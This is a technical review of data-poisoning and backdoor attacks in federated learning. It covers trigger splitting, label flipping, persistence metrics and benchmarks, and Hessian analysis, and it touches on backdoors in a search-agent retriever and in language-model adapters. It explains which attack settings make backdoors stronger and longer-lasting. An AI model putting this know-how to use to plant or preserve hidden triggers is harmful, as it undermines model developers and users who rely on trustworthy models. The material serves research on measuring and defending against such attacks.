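When one malicious client took part in a single round, data poisoning failed, but model replacement immediately raised the attack success rate to almost 100% without affecting accuracy on the main task. Data poisoning with a pixel-pattern trigger had a measured success rate of 10%, which was no better than chance because a tenth of the test images were birds, the target class. Xie and colleagues avoid this problem by excluding test inputs that belong to the target class.

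Bagdasaryan and colleagues also let the attacker control several clients, which the server selected at random over 100 rounds. The earlier comparison of 1% of the clients with 20% comes from these runs on CIFAR-10. In word prediction, 0.01% of the clients, or about eight people, were enough for an average success rate of 50%. To match this, data poisoning needed 0.5% of the clients (400 out of 80,000) according to the paper's introduction, but 2.5% according to its results, which is either 50 or 250 times as many.

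Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested each image backdoor feature on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of only three held-back pictures. A success rate of 100% on green cars therefore means that the model misclassified every version of three pictures of green cars.

The server's settings also made data poisoning look weaker on CIFAR-10 than it would be under plain FedAvg. Only ten clients took part in each round, but the server added a hundredth of each update to the model instead of a tenth. Honest updates shrank by the same factor, but a backdoor that training on honest data does not counteract would build up ten times more slowly.

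Data poisoning did better in later experiments with ordinary averaging. In *SoK*, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) had 4 of 100 clients train on triggered CIFAR-10 pictures and submit their updates without enlarging them. The success rate reached 72.7% in a calibration run where these clients did no more local training than honest ones. With ten clients per round over 200 rounds, the four would have contributed about 80 updates. In *Beyond Corner Patches*, two of eight clients were malicious in every round, so they supplied a quarter of every average. Mixing clean and triggered examples there gave success rates of 77% to 97%. Wang and colleagues also installed edge-case backdoors with poisoned data alone, though this took longer when the attacker took part less often.

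The failure of data poisoning in 2018 is therefore good evidence about a client that appears once among many, but not about an institution that takes part in every round.

### Splitting the trigger among clients

Several malicious clients can split one trigger between them. Xie and colleagues proposed this distributed backdoor attack in 2020. Their full trigger for images consists of four short bars, and each of four clients trains with only one bar. The global model responds to the whole trigger even though no client's data contain it. Xie and colleagues reported that the attack worked better and lasted longer than a centralised attack with the full trigger. It has since become a standard test for defences.

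In November 2026, Lian and colleagues showed that Xie and colleagues' comparison of split and full triggers had also varied the number of attackers. Xie and colleagues had matched the total number of trigger pixels, but they had compared four malicious clients with one, and four clients submit more poisoned updates. Lian and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of distributed backdoors and found none that compared split and full triggers used by the same number of attackers.

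They then made the comparison themselves, in a project of 875 training runs. A single client trained with the full trigger in the first version, four clients trained with the full trigger in the second, and the same four clients trained with one bar each in the third. The table gives the average change in attack success rate at the end of the attack window, in percentage points.

| Data and network | One attacker → four | Full trigger → split trigger |
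|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | +35.5 | −0.6 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | +34.8 | −5.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | +33.9 | +1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | +64.6 | −53.8 |
| MNIST, fully connected | +12.6 | +0.7 |
| MNIST, convolutional | +50.5 | −56.1 |

The two large losses from splitting are misleading. Lian and colleagues chose the amount of local training to suit the full trigger, and on the small convolutional networks it was often too little for single bars. When each version used its own best setting, splitting gained 0.8 points on Fashion-MNIST and 1.7 on MNIST.

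The experiments also included measurements after 100 rounds of honest training and some runs with 14 attackers instead of four. In every setting where the effect of adding attackers was measured, it raised the success rate in every repetition, by 7.5 to 83.4 points on average. With equal tuning, splitting the trigger changed the success rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points. In an imitation of the 2020 experiment, with enlarged updates, a single client that injected the full trigger four times came within 6.1 points of four clients that each injected it once. Most of the advantage previously credited to splitting therefore came from the additional poisoned updates. Each comparison had only five repetitions, and all of them used pixel patches in images, so the finding may not carry over to phrases or semantic triggers.

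Splitting the trigger changes what the model learns. Models trained on separate bars responded to their best single bar at a median of 86% of the rate for the full trigger, compared with 19% for models trained on the full trigger. An extension of the two-number model suggests why. In this version, each bar has its own number in place of *b*, and *a* stays at −4. If the four bars always appear together in training, 2 each is enough to bring their total to 8, and one bar alone then gives a 0.12 probability of "bird". If each bar appears alone in training, each number has to reach 8, and any one bar is then enough to activate the backdoor. A test that uses only the full trigger would not reveal this difference.

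The position of the bars also mattered, but the two papers disagree on how. Xie and colleagues had little success with one bar in each corner of the image, and suspected that the bars were too far apart for a convolutional network to combine. Lian and colleagues found that, with this arrangement on CIFAR-10, the split trigger was more successful than the full one, by 7.1 points with ResNet-18. The distance between bars would not prevent this if the network learned each bar as a separate trigger. The results may differ because of how the poison was delivered, since Xie and colleagues had each client submit one enlarged update, while Lian and colleagues used ordinary updates spread over 200 rounds.

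## Where the two attacks meet and how they differ

A backdoor that uses a pixel trigger is easy to distinguish from label flipping because the attacker has to alter the image. A semantic backdoor is harder to distinguish because the attacker can create one by changing only labels. For example, a client that relabels all its car images "bird" is flipping labels, but if it relabels only the green cars, Bagdasaryan and colleagues call the result a semantic backdoor.

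Published definitions differ on what separates a backdoor from a label flip. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, define a backdoor as adding a secret pattern to an example and relabelling it. By that definition, relabelling the green cars is a label flip. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues include "a particular label" among the conditions that can trigger a backdoor, so even relabelling every car could count as a backdoor.

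### Borderline cases

In *SparseFed*, Panda, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021) use "semantic backdoor" for an attack that makes a model read every handwritten 7 as a 1. They acknowledge that the model then fails on the whole class, so a test on ordinary 7s would expose the attack. In the narrower version in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, the attacker wants the model to misread only the 7s of certain writers, typically 30 out of 3,383, who together wrote about 300 of them. Their handwriting serves as the trigger, although the writers have nothing obvious in common.

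*Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda et al., 2022) contrasts edge-case backdoors with "base-case" backdoors, which target common inputs. Its base case for images relabels 512 pictures from class 5 as class 9, which in CIFAR-10 labels dogs as trucks. Nothing sets these dogs apart from the others, so there is no trigger, and the attack looks like label flipping on a sample of one class. The sample is about a twelfth of the 6,000 dogs in CIFAR-10. The paper uses the same recipe on CIFAR-100, where it covers most of the class because each class has only 600 pictures. Success is also measured on the poisoned dataset itself, so a high score could mean that the model takes dogs in general for trucks, or only that it has memorised those pictures.

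Panda and colleagues also test an attack that fits neither the label-flipping nor the backdoor category. The attacker chooses up to 500 images at random, spread equally over the classes, and mislabels each one. The images share no source class and no trigger. Since no class loses more than a few images, testing each class separately would show little.

### A criterion based on honest examples

It is more useful to ask how narrow the set of attacked inputs is and whether honest clients hold correctly labelled examples of those inputs. The table applies both questions to the cases above and to a pixel trigger.

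| Relabelled inputs | What sets them apart from the rest of their class | Correctly labelled examples on honest clients |
|---|---|---|
| All cars | Nothing, they are the whole class | Many |
| A sample of 512 dogs | Nothing the model could generalise from | Many other dogs |
| 7s by 30 chosen writers | Handwriting, to some extent | Some |
| Green cars | Colour | None in the main experiment |
| Images with a pixel pattern | The pattern | None |

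An attack on a small number of images is narrow only if the model can also tell those images apart from the rest of their class. The 512 dogs are a small part of their class, but a model that learns to call them trucks from their general appearance will also call other dogs trucks, and honest clients have labelled those dogs correctly. Green cars are different because the model can separate them by colour. By this criterion, Neurotoxin's image base case is closer to label flipping than to a backdoor, unless the model memorises the pictures.

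Honest clients can hold more or fewer examples that resemble the attacker's. Bagdasaryan and colleagues gave the attacker all the green cars in the training data, but they note that the attack also works when honest clients have similar images, though the backdoor then fades sooner. They suspect that their striped-wall backdoor worked better than the green-car one because green cars were closer to what honest clients already had. For text, Zhang and colleagues similarly separate base cases from edge cases by whether the trigger's words are common in the dataset.

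In the edge-case tests by Wang and colleagues, correctly labelled copies on honest clients weakened the attack, which supports this part of the criterion. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* also reports that attacks became harder as the number of chosen writers rose from 10 to 50. This result is harder to interpret because, with more writers, honest clients have more correct examples but the model also has more styles to learn, and the experiment did not separate the two effects.

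Flipping the labels of a whole class can also count as a backdoor under this criterion. If no honest client has any examples of cars, honest clients' updates will counteract flipped car labels no more than they would a secret trigger.

### Why a flipped class needs a majority

Suppose the clients together hold many source-class examples that the model cannot tell apart, and a fraction *q* of them have the target label. The model has to give all of them the same probability *p* of being in the target class. Its average loss on them is

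$$L(p) = -q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

and the slope of this loss is

$$\frac{dL}{dp} = \frac{p-q}{p(1-p)}$$

which is zero at *p* = *q*. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's probability matches the share of false labels. If a fifth of the airplanes have the label "bird", the best the model can do is to give every airplane a 0.2 probability of being a bird. At that point each false label pushes the bird score up by 0.8 and each true label pushes it down by 0.2, but there are four times as many true labels, so the pushes cancel.

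A classifier outputs the most probable class, so at *q* = 0.2 it still classifies every airplane correctly. Its output changes only when *q* passes one half, and then it changes for all these examples at once. *q* is a share of the source-class examples, which can differ greatly from the share of malicious clients.

For a backdoor, the same formula applies to the inputs that contain the trigger. If only malicious clients have such inputs, all of them carry the target label, so *q* = 1 and the loss keeps falling as *p* approaches 1, even if there are very few of these inputs. Having fewer slows the learning, because the triggered examples contribute less to each average, but there are no correctly labeled triggered examples to push *p* back down. Honest data limit the backdoor only indirectly. In the two-number model of cars and birds, ordinary cars keep *a* at about −4, so *b* has to exceed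 4 before the trigger changes the answer.

If honest clients hold correctly labelled green cars, *q* falls below 1 and the majority rule applies within the green cars. For example, if the attacker has 27 green cars and honest clients have 3, *q* = 0.9.

An experiment by Fung and colleagues came close to testing the rule directly. Ten honest clients each held the examples of a different digit, so a single client had all the honest 1s. One or two malicious clients then joined, holding 1s labelled as 7s. The model was a single-layer softmax classifier, and every client contributed one equally weighted gradient step in each of 3,000 iterations.

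| Malicious clients | Share of influence on the 1s | 1s recognised | 1s read as 7s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 96.5% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 1/2 | 60.7% | 35.9% |
| 2 | 2/3 | 0.0% | 96.2% |

The rule predicts a tie with one malicious client and a complete flip with two, and the results are close. Accuracy on the other nine digits fell only from 90.2% to 88.8%. Two malicious clients out of twelve could take over the class because only one honest client held it. Fung and colleagues likewise conclude that, in general, an attacker needs more influence on the class than all the honest clients combined.

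### Both attacks on one system

Perifanis and Pavlidis ran a backdoor attack on the same sketch classifier they had used for label flipping, in which malicious clients relabelled circles as donuts. The clients trained only the last layer, which has 12,810 of the network's 970,762 parameters, while the remaining layers, known as the backbone, stayed frozen. All ten clients took part in each of 50 rounds, and the same clients were malicious in both attacks. For the backdoor, each malicious client took a fifth of its training sketches, none of them donuts, added a 32-pixel pattern to the corner of each, and labelled them "donut".

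| Malicious clients | Circles with false labels | ASR, label flipping | All training data with trigger | ASR, backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (control) | 0% | 0.6% | 0% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 2.2% | 0.6% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 64.3% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 21.9% |
| 5 | 21.4% | 0.6% | 10.0% | 31.3% |
| 10 | 100% | 97.8% | 20.0% | 54.7% |

Perifanis and Pavlidis picked the malicious clients separately for each row, and because the data were non-IID, the five malicious clients happened to hold far fewer circles than the three did. These five made up half of the clients and half of the weight in the average, but only 21.4% of the circles had false labels, and the success rate was the same as in the control run. Perifanis and Pavlidis explain this with the pooled-loss argument that FedAvg approximately minimises the loss over all clients' data, so predicting "donut" for a circle lowers the loss only when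 most circles have that label.

The backdoor's success rate rose with every increase in triggered data, with no such threshold, and reached 21.9% when fewer than 7% of the training examples contained the trigger. The runs with three malicious clients make the fairest comparison because the amounts of poison were almost equal, at 888 relabelled circles and 843 triggered sketches. The backdoor had the higher success rate in those runs, although the two rates are not quite comparable, because the flip was tested on 500 ordinary circles and the backdoor on 4,500 sketches from nine classes with the trigger added. The backdoor also did less visible damage, lowering clean accuracy by 0.3 points, compared with 1.1 for the flip.

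Every triggered training example had the target label, so by this argument the backdoor's success rate should eventually approach 100%, but it was only 54.7% even when all ten clients were malicious. The frozen layers are a likely reason, because the last layer can respond to the pattern only as far as the features below it register the pattern. If they didn't register it at all, the last layer couldn't distinguish triggered sketches from plain ones, and the attack would amount to false labels on a little over a fifth of the sketches in the other nine classes. By the majority rule, those labels would have no effect. The actual result lies between these extremes, so the features probably register the pattern weakly.

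The training was also unfinished. With five malicious clients, the success rate rose by four points in the last ten rounds. With all ten malicious, clean accuracy dropped from about 97.7% to 95.9% and then recovered to 96.8%. In the two-number model, training likewise first raises the target score for all inputs and later confines the increase to inputs with the trigger.

### Why 64.3% was not enough

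With three malicious clients, nearly two-thirds of the circles were labelled "donut", yet the model mistook only 12.6% of the test circles for donuts. Too little training is at best a partial explanation. The majority rule applies to the end result of training, and this run had not finished either, but the success rate rose only from 11.8% to 12.6% in the last ten rounds. At that pace, it would need more than 450 further rounds to reach 50%.

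The rule also assumes that the model cannot distinguish the relabelled examples from the test examples, and here it probably could. To give the clients something to learn, Perifanis and Pavlidis assigned them the sketches that were hardest for the starting model, which classified 90.3% of these correctly, compared with 97.7% of the test sketches. The model could therefore learn to label some odd-looking circles as donuts while still recognising neat ones. Its earlier training had also included 403 of the 500 test circles, with correct labels, which may have made them harder to flip.

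When all ten clients were malicious, these differences did not stop the model from classifying more than 80% of the test circles as donuts by round 7. Correct labels on the remaining 35.7% of circles must therefore have made a large difference in the run with three malicious clients.

The local training method may have added to that difference. The clients used Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each parameter so that larger gradients do not produce proportionally larger steps. A client with many circles would then change the model less than its number of circles suggests. The seven honest clients held a third of the circles but had about two-thirds of the weight in the average, so they could have had more influence than they would in a pooled dataset. Perifanis and Pavlidis ran each setting only once and did not test these causes separately.

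### Why less than half can do damage

The opposite mismatch appears in the experiments by Tolpegin and colleagues, where making 10% of the clients malicious was enough to lower recall for several source classes. Their data were IID, so about 10% of the source-class examples had false labels, far below one half.

One reason is that real images are not all clear cases. Suppose that, among images that look alike to the model, a share *s* belong to the source class and a share *t* to the target class. After the attacker flips a fraction *q* of the source examples, the source label remains on *s*(1 − *q*) of the images, and the target label is on *t* + *qs*. The target label becomes the more common one when

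$$q > \frac{s-t}{2s}$$

For images that are certainly airplanes, *s* = 1 and *t* = 0, so the threshold is again one half. For blurry shapes that are airplanes 55% of the time and birds 40% of the time, the threshold is only about 14%. As *q* rises, it passes the thresholds of more images, so recall falls gradually instead of collapsing at one half.

The unpoisoned CIFAR-10 network was 78.3% accurate, compared with 97.7% for the sketch classifier, so the CIFAR-10 network presumably had many more images of this kind. However, the explanation also implies that pairs of classes the model already confuses should suffer most, and Tolpegin and colleagues did not consistently find that.

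Random client selection also makes the share of false labels vary between rounds. In the sketch experiment, the share never changed because every client took part in every round. Tolpegin and colleagues drew 5 of 50 clients per round. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* points out that the number of malicious clients in a round then follows a hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing from a pool without replacement. If 15 of the 50 clients are malicious, they form a majority of the five in about 15% of rounds, or about 30 rounds out of 200. In those rounds, most of the source-class examples have false labels, though only 30% do overall.

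This helps explain the large losses at 30%, but not those at 10%. At 10%, 5 of the 50 clients are malicious, and they form a majority in about 0.5% of rounds, or roughly once per run.

Training from scratch may account for some of the rest. The frozen layers of the sketch classifier had learned to represent circles and donuts before the attack began, and false labels could not change them. In the CIFAR-10 network, every layer was still learning, so false labels could also affect the features that the last layer uses to distinguish airplanes from birds. Isolating this effect would require running the same flips on the same data with frozen and unfrozen layers. Perifanis and Pavlidis plan to unfreeze part of their network in future work.

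The majority rule also holds only for clients that train as prescribed. In one experiment by Panda and colleagues, 1,000 of 35,000 simulated devices (under 3%) tampered with their updates to make the model classify 7s as 1s. The server capped the size of each update but used no other defence, and the attack succeeded on all 3,000 targeted 7s.

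## What persistence means and how it is measured

Most of the success rates given so far were measured while the attack was still under way or just after it ended. Papers on federated learning use "persistence" for at least four things: success while malicious clients keep taking part, success after they have left, success after someone retrains the model to remove the attack, and a difference in the parameters that may not show in the model's outputs. An attack can persist in one of these senses without persisting in the others.

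### Four meanings of persistence

While the attacker is still participating, a steady success rate shows only that poisoning and honest correction are in balance. In the earlier single-parameter example, where honest clients halved the change each round, the global parameter levelled off near 0.18. It would stay there for 2,000 rounds if the malicious client kept participating, but would fall below 0.006 five rounds after that client left.

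Papers on durable backdoors mostly study how well the backdoor works after the attack window, when honest clients continue ordinary training and nobody tries to remove the backdoor. In this setting, only ordinary training can undo it. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), for example, removes the malicious clients after 400 rounds and tracks the attack's success rate from then on.

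Deliberate retraining tests persistence differently because the developer chooses the data and the amount of training. Zhang and colleagues mention a server that retrains the model on devices it trusts. Outside federated learning, *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) tests a backdoor in a document retriever, the component that finds sources for an AI search agent. On one set of questions, F1 (a measure of how well the answers match the correct ones) was 54% for ordinary queries and 26% for queries with the trigger. A large gap remained after 5 to 30 epochs of training on clean data. The defender also planted a second backdoor and trained it away, to see whether this would remove the attacker's too. The defender's trigger went from always working to never working, but the attacker's backdoor survived.

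An attack can leave a residual effect in the parameters even when its success rate has fallen to zero. One test for this is how easily the backdoor comes back. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) applied existing defences to backdoored image classifiers until the triggers rarely worked. They then trained the models for five more epochs on 1,000 examples, a few of which contained the trigger. With two of the best defences, the success rate rose again by about 82 and 85 percentage points on average. Previously unpoisoned models kept a low success rate after the same training, so the extra examples did not simply install a new backdoor.

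That comparison with unpoisoned models is essential. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, studied backdoors in adapters, small sets of added parameters that customise a language model. One defence cut the backdoor's success rate from 60.4% to zero. Fu and Gao then trained defended adapters on five poisoned examples. After one pass, the success rate was back above 90% for most of the existing defences they tested. A clean model was still at 0% after one pass but reached 100% after two, so only the first-pass result is evidence of a leftover backdoor.

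*BadFU* (2025) describes a backdoor in federated learning that stays dormant in the global model until a client makes a legitimate request for the server to unlearn its data. Testing the trigger before that request would reveal little. However, a lasting difference in parameters is not harmful in itself, since two honest training runs with different random seeds also end with different parameters.

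### Lifespan

Zhang and colleagues proposed lifespan as a measure of how long a backdoor works after the attacker leaves. Let $A_t$ be the attack success rate in round *t* after the attack window, and κ a threshold, which they set at 50%. In words, they define lifespan as the first round in which success drops below the threshold. Their formula, however, is

$$L = \max\{t : A_t > \kappa\}$$

which is the last round in which success is above it. If success falls once and stays down, the two definitions differ by a single round, but if it dips and recovers, they can differ by any amount.

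Suppose the success rates in the first five rounds after an attack are 90, 45, 80, 60 and 30%, and success stays below 50% from then on. Papers on persistence could summarise these rounds in five ways.

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| First round below 50% | Round 2 |
| Last round above 50% | Round 4 |
| Round from which success stays below 50% | Round 5 |
| Number of rounds above 50% | 3 |
| Success rate at a fixed time, here round 3 | 80% |

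*Chameleon* (Dai and Li, 2023) measures persistence as the number of rounds from the end of the attack to the last round in which the attack's success rate is above a chosen threshold. *Beyond Traditional Threats* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the success rate a fixed number of rounds after the attack, such as 120. This avoids choosing a threshold, but the success rate in a single round may be unusually high or low.

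A developer who might release the model from any of these rounds would probably find the number of rounds above the threshold most useful, since it gives the chance of picking a bad one (here three in five). The last round above the threshold can be badly misleading. If success stays near 10% for 500 rounds but jumps to 51% once, in round 400, the lifespan by this measure is 400 rounds.

The length of the experiment also limits the lifespan it can measure. In *SPA* (2025), the attack window ran from round 2,000 to round 2,100 and training stopped at round 3,000. The paper reports that the success rate stayed above 90% for more than 900 rounds after the window, until training ended. With further training, the backdoor might have failed soon or lasted for thousands more rounds.

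### Why persistence claims need a control run

The attack success rate includes inputs that the model would have got wrong without an attack. In the experiments by Tolpegin and colleagues, an unpoisoned model mistook 200 of 1,000 dogs for cats. This 20% error rate is already above a threshold of 15%, so with that threshold a dog-to-cat attack would be assigned an endless lifespan even if no attack had taken place.

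A control run measures this background rate by repeating the training without the attack and testing the same inputs for the same wrong answer. The rate was below 1% in Perifanis and Pavlidis's sketch-classifier experiments, so almost all the success of their stronger attacks came from the poisoning. It can be much higher for triggers that an attacker optimises against the current model. In *BackFed*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that such triggers could reach 60% success on CIFAR-10 before the model was poisoned. The triggers were acting as adversarial examples, so a model without a backdoor could appear to have a permanent one under the usual 50% threshold.

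The background rate also depends on the number of classes. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares nine attacks on systems in which organisations hold different information about the same people. It reports clean accuracy without an attack, but not the attack success rate without one. One attack had an average success rate of 33.33% on a dataset with three classes and 5.56% on one with eighteen. These rates are one third and one eighteenth, the same as for a trigger with no effect when the average covers every possible target class.

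*DOPA* (2025) starts an attacked run and an honest run from the same trained model and compares their average clean accuracy over 50 rounds. A persistence claim needs the same comparison for the attack's success rate, over the whole period the claim covers. A measurement taken just before the attack is not enough, because the model's ordinary errors change as training continues.

### STAIN-FL: 336 rounds or three?

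In *STAIN-FL* (August 2026), Kaur, Mohan and colleagues report a backdoor that lasts for hundreds of rounds. They simulated four surveillance agencies training a shared model to distinguish ordinary videos from those showing incidents such as robberies and accidents. All four took part in each of 1,000 rounds. One agency, which held 582 of the 1,520 videos, relabelled its dark videos of incidents as normal, making darkness a semantic trigger. It also tampered with its updates, so this was model poisoning.

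The attack began at round 50. In the "continuous" version, the agency attacked in every round of the window, and in the "sparse" version it attacked in only some of them. Kaur and colleagues tested both versions with FedAvg and with FedProx, a variant that keeps each client's model closer to the global one. They also tried five settings for which parameters the attacker changed. They ran each of the 20 combinations five times. They measured the success rate, which they called backdoor accuracy, as the share of dark incident videos that the model classified as normal.

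For sparse attacks under FedAvg, backdoor accuracy reportedly stayed above 25% for an average of 336 rounds after the attack. The table gives the averages at this and other thresholds.

| Threshold | Rounds above it | Rounds until success settles below it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 20 |
| 40% | 15 | 20 |
| 30% | 137 | 33 |
| 25% | 336 | 120 |

The 336 rounds were scattered over the 919 rounds after the attack, so backdoor accuracy was below 25% in nearly two-thirds of them. At the 50% threshold that Zhang and colleagues use, the backdoor worked in only two or three rounds.

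The two columns are also inconsistent. Kaur and colleagues define settling as the point at which backdoor accuracy falls below the 25% threshold and stays there. In one setting they report settling after 250 rounds but count 382 rounds above the threshold. If accuracy had stayed below 25% from round 250, that count could have been at most 250. The settling measure may cover only a stretch of about 20 rounds, since its lowest reported value is 20. Or Kaur and colleagues may have applied it to the average of the five runs, which would fluctuate less than any single run.

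The larger problem is that Kaur and colleagues compare clean accuracy with its level in the five rounds before the attack, but report no such baseline for backdoor accuracy and no run without an attack. Dark videos are hard to classify, so even a model trained without the attack might miss many of the incidents in them.

A model that missed 23% of dark incidents without any attack could account for most of the 336 rounds in which backdoor accuracy exceeded 25%. Kaur and colleagues report an average standard deviation of 6.1 points. For a rough estimate, suppose that backdoor accuracy stayed around 23% for all 919 rounds, with normally distributed fluctuations of that size. It would then exceed 25% in about 340 rounds and 30% in about 115, close to the reported 336 and 137. It would exceed 40% in only two or three, so most of the 15 reported rounds above 40% probably do reflect the attack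 as it faded.

The similar results across settings support the same conclusion. All 20 combinations had between 272 and 387 rounds above 25%, although the attacks differed greatly in strength. Under FedAvg, continuous attacks reached a higher average peak than sparse attacks (77.1% against 56.7%) but then spent fewer rounds above 25% (301 against 336).

Kaur and colleagues interpret this as evidence that sparse poisoning embeds a backdoor that is harder to dilute. Their settling times give this interpretation little support. They average 120 rounds for sparse attacks and 82 for continuous ones, but nearly all of the difference comes from one of the five parameter settings. In the other four, the averages are 88 and 89. A shared background error rate would be a simpler explanation. Without a control run, the experiment is weak evidence for their conclusion that honest training cannot remove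 the backdoor.

### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

Even with a control run, one attack can appear more persistent than another because it was stronger when it ended. Vuillod, Moëllic and Dutertre (2025) found in *Watch Out for the Lifespan* that raising the final success rate from 93.5% to 99.8% more than tripled the lifespan.

Two backdoors can also have the same success rate but differ in strength. In the earlier two-number model of cars and birds, the trigger changes the answer as long as *b* is above 4. If one attack ends with *b* = 8 and another with *b* = 12, both have a success rate of 100%. If honest training then shrinks *b* by 2% a round, the first backdoor lasts 34 rounds and the second 54. Matching attacks by their average loss on triggered inputs would be better, because the loss keeps falling after the success rate reaches its maximum.

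The learning rate determines how much honest training can undo in one round. Some servers multiply the average update by a server learning rate before adding it to the model. Dao and colleagues found that a higher rate made a pixel backdoor stronger during the attack but quicker to fade afterwards. At a rate of 0.1, the backdoor took longer to install but lasted longer. In the two-number model, making honest updates ten times smaller would reduce the shrinkage from 2% to about 0.2% a round and extend the first lifespan from 34 rounds to 346, without any change to the backdoor itself.

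The number of local steps has a similar effect, because honest clients that take more steps usually move the model further in each round. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, honest clients made two passes over their data per round on CIFAR-10 but one on the other two datasets, so the amount of honest training in 120 rounds differed between datasets.

The number of clients per round affects both the weight of each malicious update and how much the average of the honest updates varies. Experiments that change this number can easily change something else too. Zhang and colleagues report that, for one of their text triggers, the baseline attack had a lifespan of 17 rounds with ten clients per round and 56 rounds with 100. But the attacker took part in 150 rounds in the larger experiment instead of 40, so either change could explain the longer lifespan.

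The random seed determines which clients take part in each round. If 10 of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws 10 per round, the last round of the attack window contains no malicious clients in about 33% of runs and three or more in about 6%. The backdoor's strength at the end of the window therefore varies between runs even when every other setting is the same. Zhao and colleagues recommend reporting the mean and variance over several seeds and over training epochs, instead of only the final result.

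### What the BackFed benchmark standardises

Dao and colleagues built BackFed because attack studies differed in nearly all these respects. Some studies let the attacker take part once, some at fixed intervals, and some in every round of the window. Some weighted clients by dataset size, and others weighted them equally. Studies also differed in whether the malicious clients shared one dataset, which Dao and colleagues found greatly affected how long some attacks lasted.

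The benchmark provides common datasets, models and ways of dividing the data. Its CIFAR-10 and Reddit tasks have the same numbers of clients, in total and per round, as the experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues. In the main image experiments, 10% of the clients are malicious, each with its own data, and the server selects clients at random and weights them equally. The attack starts after the model has converged and lasts 300 rounds, followed by 300 rounds of honest training. Dao and colleagues report the average success rate over the last 30 rounds of the window, the highest rate in any round, and the lifespan at a 50% threshold.

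Under these settings, every attack follows the same schedule, but attacks can differ in strength at the end of the window. The table gives some of the CIFAR-10 results. RobustLR is a defence that adjusts the server's learning rate separately for each parameter, based on how much the clients agree on the direction of its update.

| Attack and server rule | Average success, last 30 rounds of window | Highest success | Lifespan |
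|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised trigger (A3FL), FedAvg | 96.9% | 98.2% | 299 |
| Fixed pixel pattern, FedAvg | 58.2% | 70.5% | 263 |
| Edge case, FedAvg | 46.6% | 50.5% | 0 |
| Fixed pixel pattern, RobustLR | 11.3% | 100.0% | 97 |

The edge-case backdoor has a lifespan of zero because its success rate was already at or below the threshold when the attack ended. Its lifespan would be zero whether it then faded at once or stayed near 46% for 300 rounds. On FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset, the edge-case backdoor had a success rate of 91.6% at the end of the attack window, compared with 65.2% for the fixed pattern. Their lifespans were 198 and 48 rounds, respectively. Dao and colleagues conclude that edge-case backdoors are generally more persistent than fixed patterns. The FEMNIST lifespans are consistent with this, but the edge-case backdoor also started from a higher success rate.

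The lifespan of 299 has the same limitation as the result in *SPA*, since honest training continued for only 300 rounds. For RobustLR, the success rate averaged only 11.3% at the end of the window, yet the lifespan that followed was 97 rounds. This suggests that the rate swung up and down and was still crossing 50% long after the attackers had left. A plot of the success rate in every round, with the control run beside it, would show whether the rate swung this way or the backdoor worked steadily for 97 rounds.

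## Why honest training can leave the poison in place

After the attack window, only honest training acts on the poisoned parameters. *FL-WBC* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2021) analyzes how each gradient step of that training affects them.

They start from the residual attack effect, δ, which is the attacked model's parameters minus those it would have had if the malicious clients had trained honestly. (They subtract in the opposite order, which changes only the sign.) In both cases, the server picks the same clients after the attack, and each client uses the same batches in the same order.

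### One honest step

Let *w* be the parameters of the clean model, so that the attacked model has *w* + δ, and let *g* be the gradient of an honest client's loss. If the client takes one step with learning rate η from each model, the new difference is

$$\delta' = \delta - \eta\,\big[\,g(w+\delta) - g(w)\,\big]$$

This equation is exact. Honest training changes the effect only if the two models have different gradients. If their gradients are the same, both models get the same update and the gap between them doesn't change.

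For a small δ, the two gradients differ by about *H*δ, where *H* is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the honest loss. The Hessian describes the curvature of the loss, which is how fast its slope changes as the parameters move. Where the loss is shaped like a bowl, the slope gets steeper with distance from the bottom, so honest training pushes a displaced model back. Where the loss has no curvature, both models get the same push. To first order, then,

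$$\delta' \approx (I - \eta H)\,\delta$$

where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves δ as it is. In a full round, each selected client *k* takes *m* such steps and the server averages the results:

$$\delta_t \approx \left[\;\sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n} \prod_{i=1}^{m} \big(I - \eta H_{k,i}\big)\right]\delta_{t-1}$$

Here $H_{k,i}$ is the Hessian of client *k*'s loss at its *i*-th step. This recursion has no term for the attacker's goal, so it applies to both label flips and backdoors. Sun and colleagues conclude that an attack lasts when its effect lies in directions in which no honest client's loss has curvature.

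### Two directions over a thousand rounds

With a learning rate of 0.01 and 50 local steps per round, honest training shrinks the poison's effect at a rate that depends on the curvature of the honest loss. In a direction with a curvature of 1, each step multiplies the effect by 0.99 and each round by about 0.605, so about 0.7% is left after 10 rounds. In a direction with a curvature of 0.001, each step multiplies the effect by 0.99999, so about 61% is left after 1,000 rounds. The table adds three more cases.

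| Curvature of the honest loss | Left after 10 rounds | Left after 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | practically nothing |
| 0.01 | 95% | 0.7% |
| 0.001 | 99.5% | 61% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| −0.001 | 100.5% | 165% |

Negative curvature means that the loss is shaped like the top of a hill, where honest training drives the two models further apart.

A real attack changes the model in many directions at once. If half of a trigger's score comes from the direction with curvature 1 and half from the one with curvature 0.001, the score falls to 50% of its original value within ten rounds but is still at 30% after a thousand. A steep early drop in the success rate is therefore poor evidence that the remaining effect will soon disappear.

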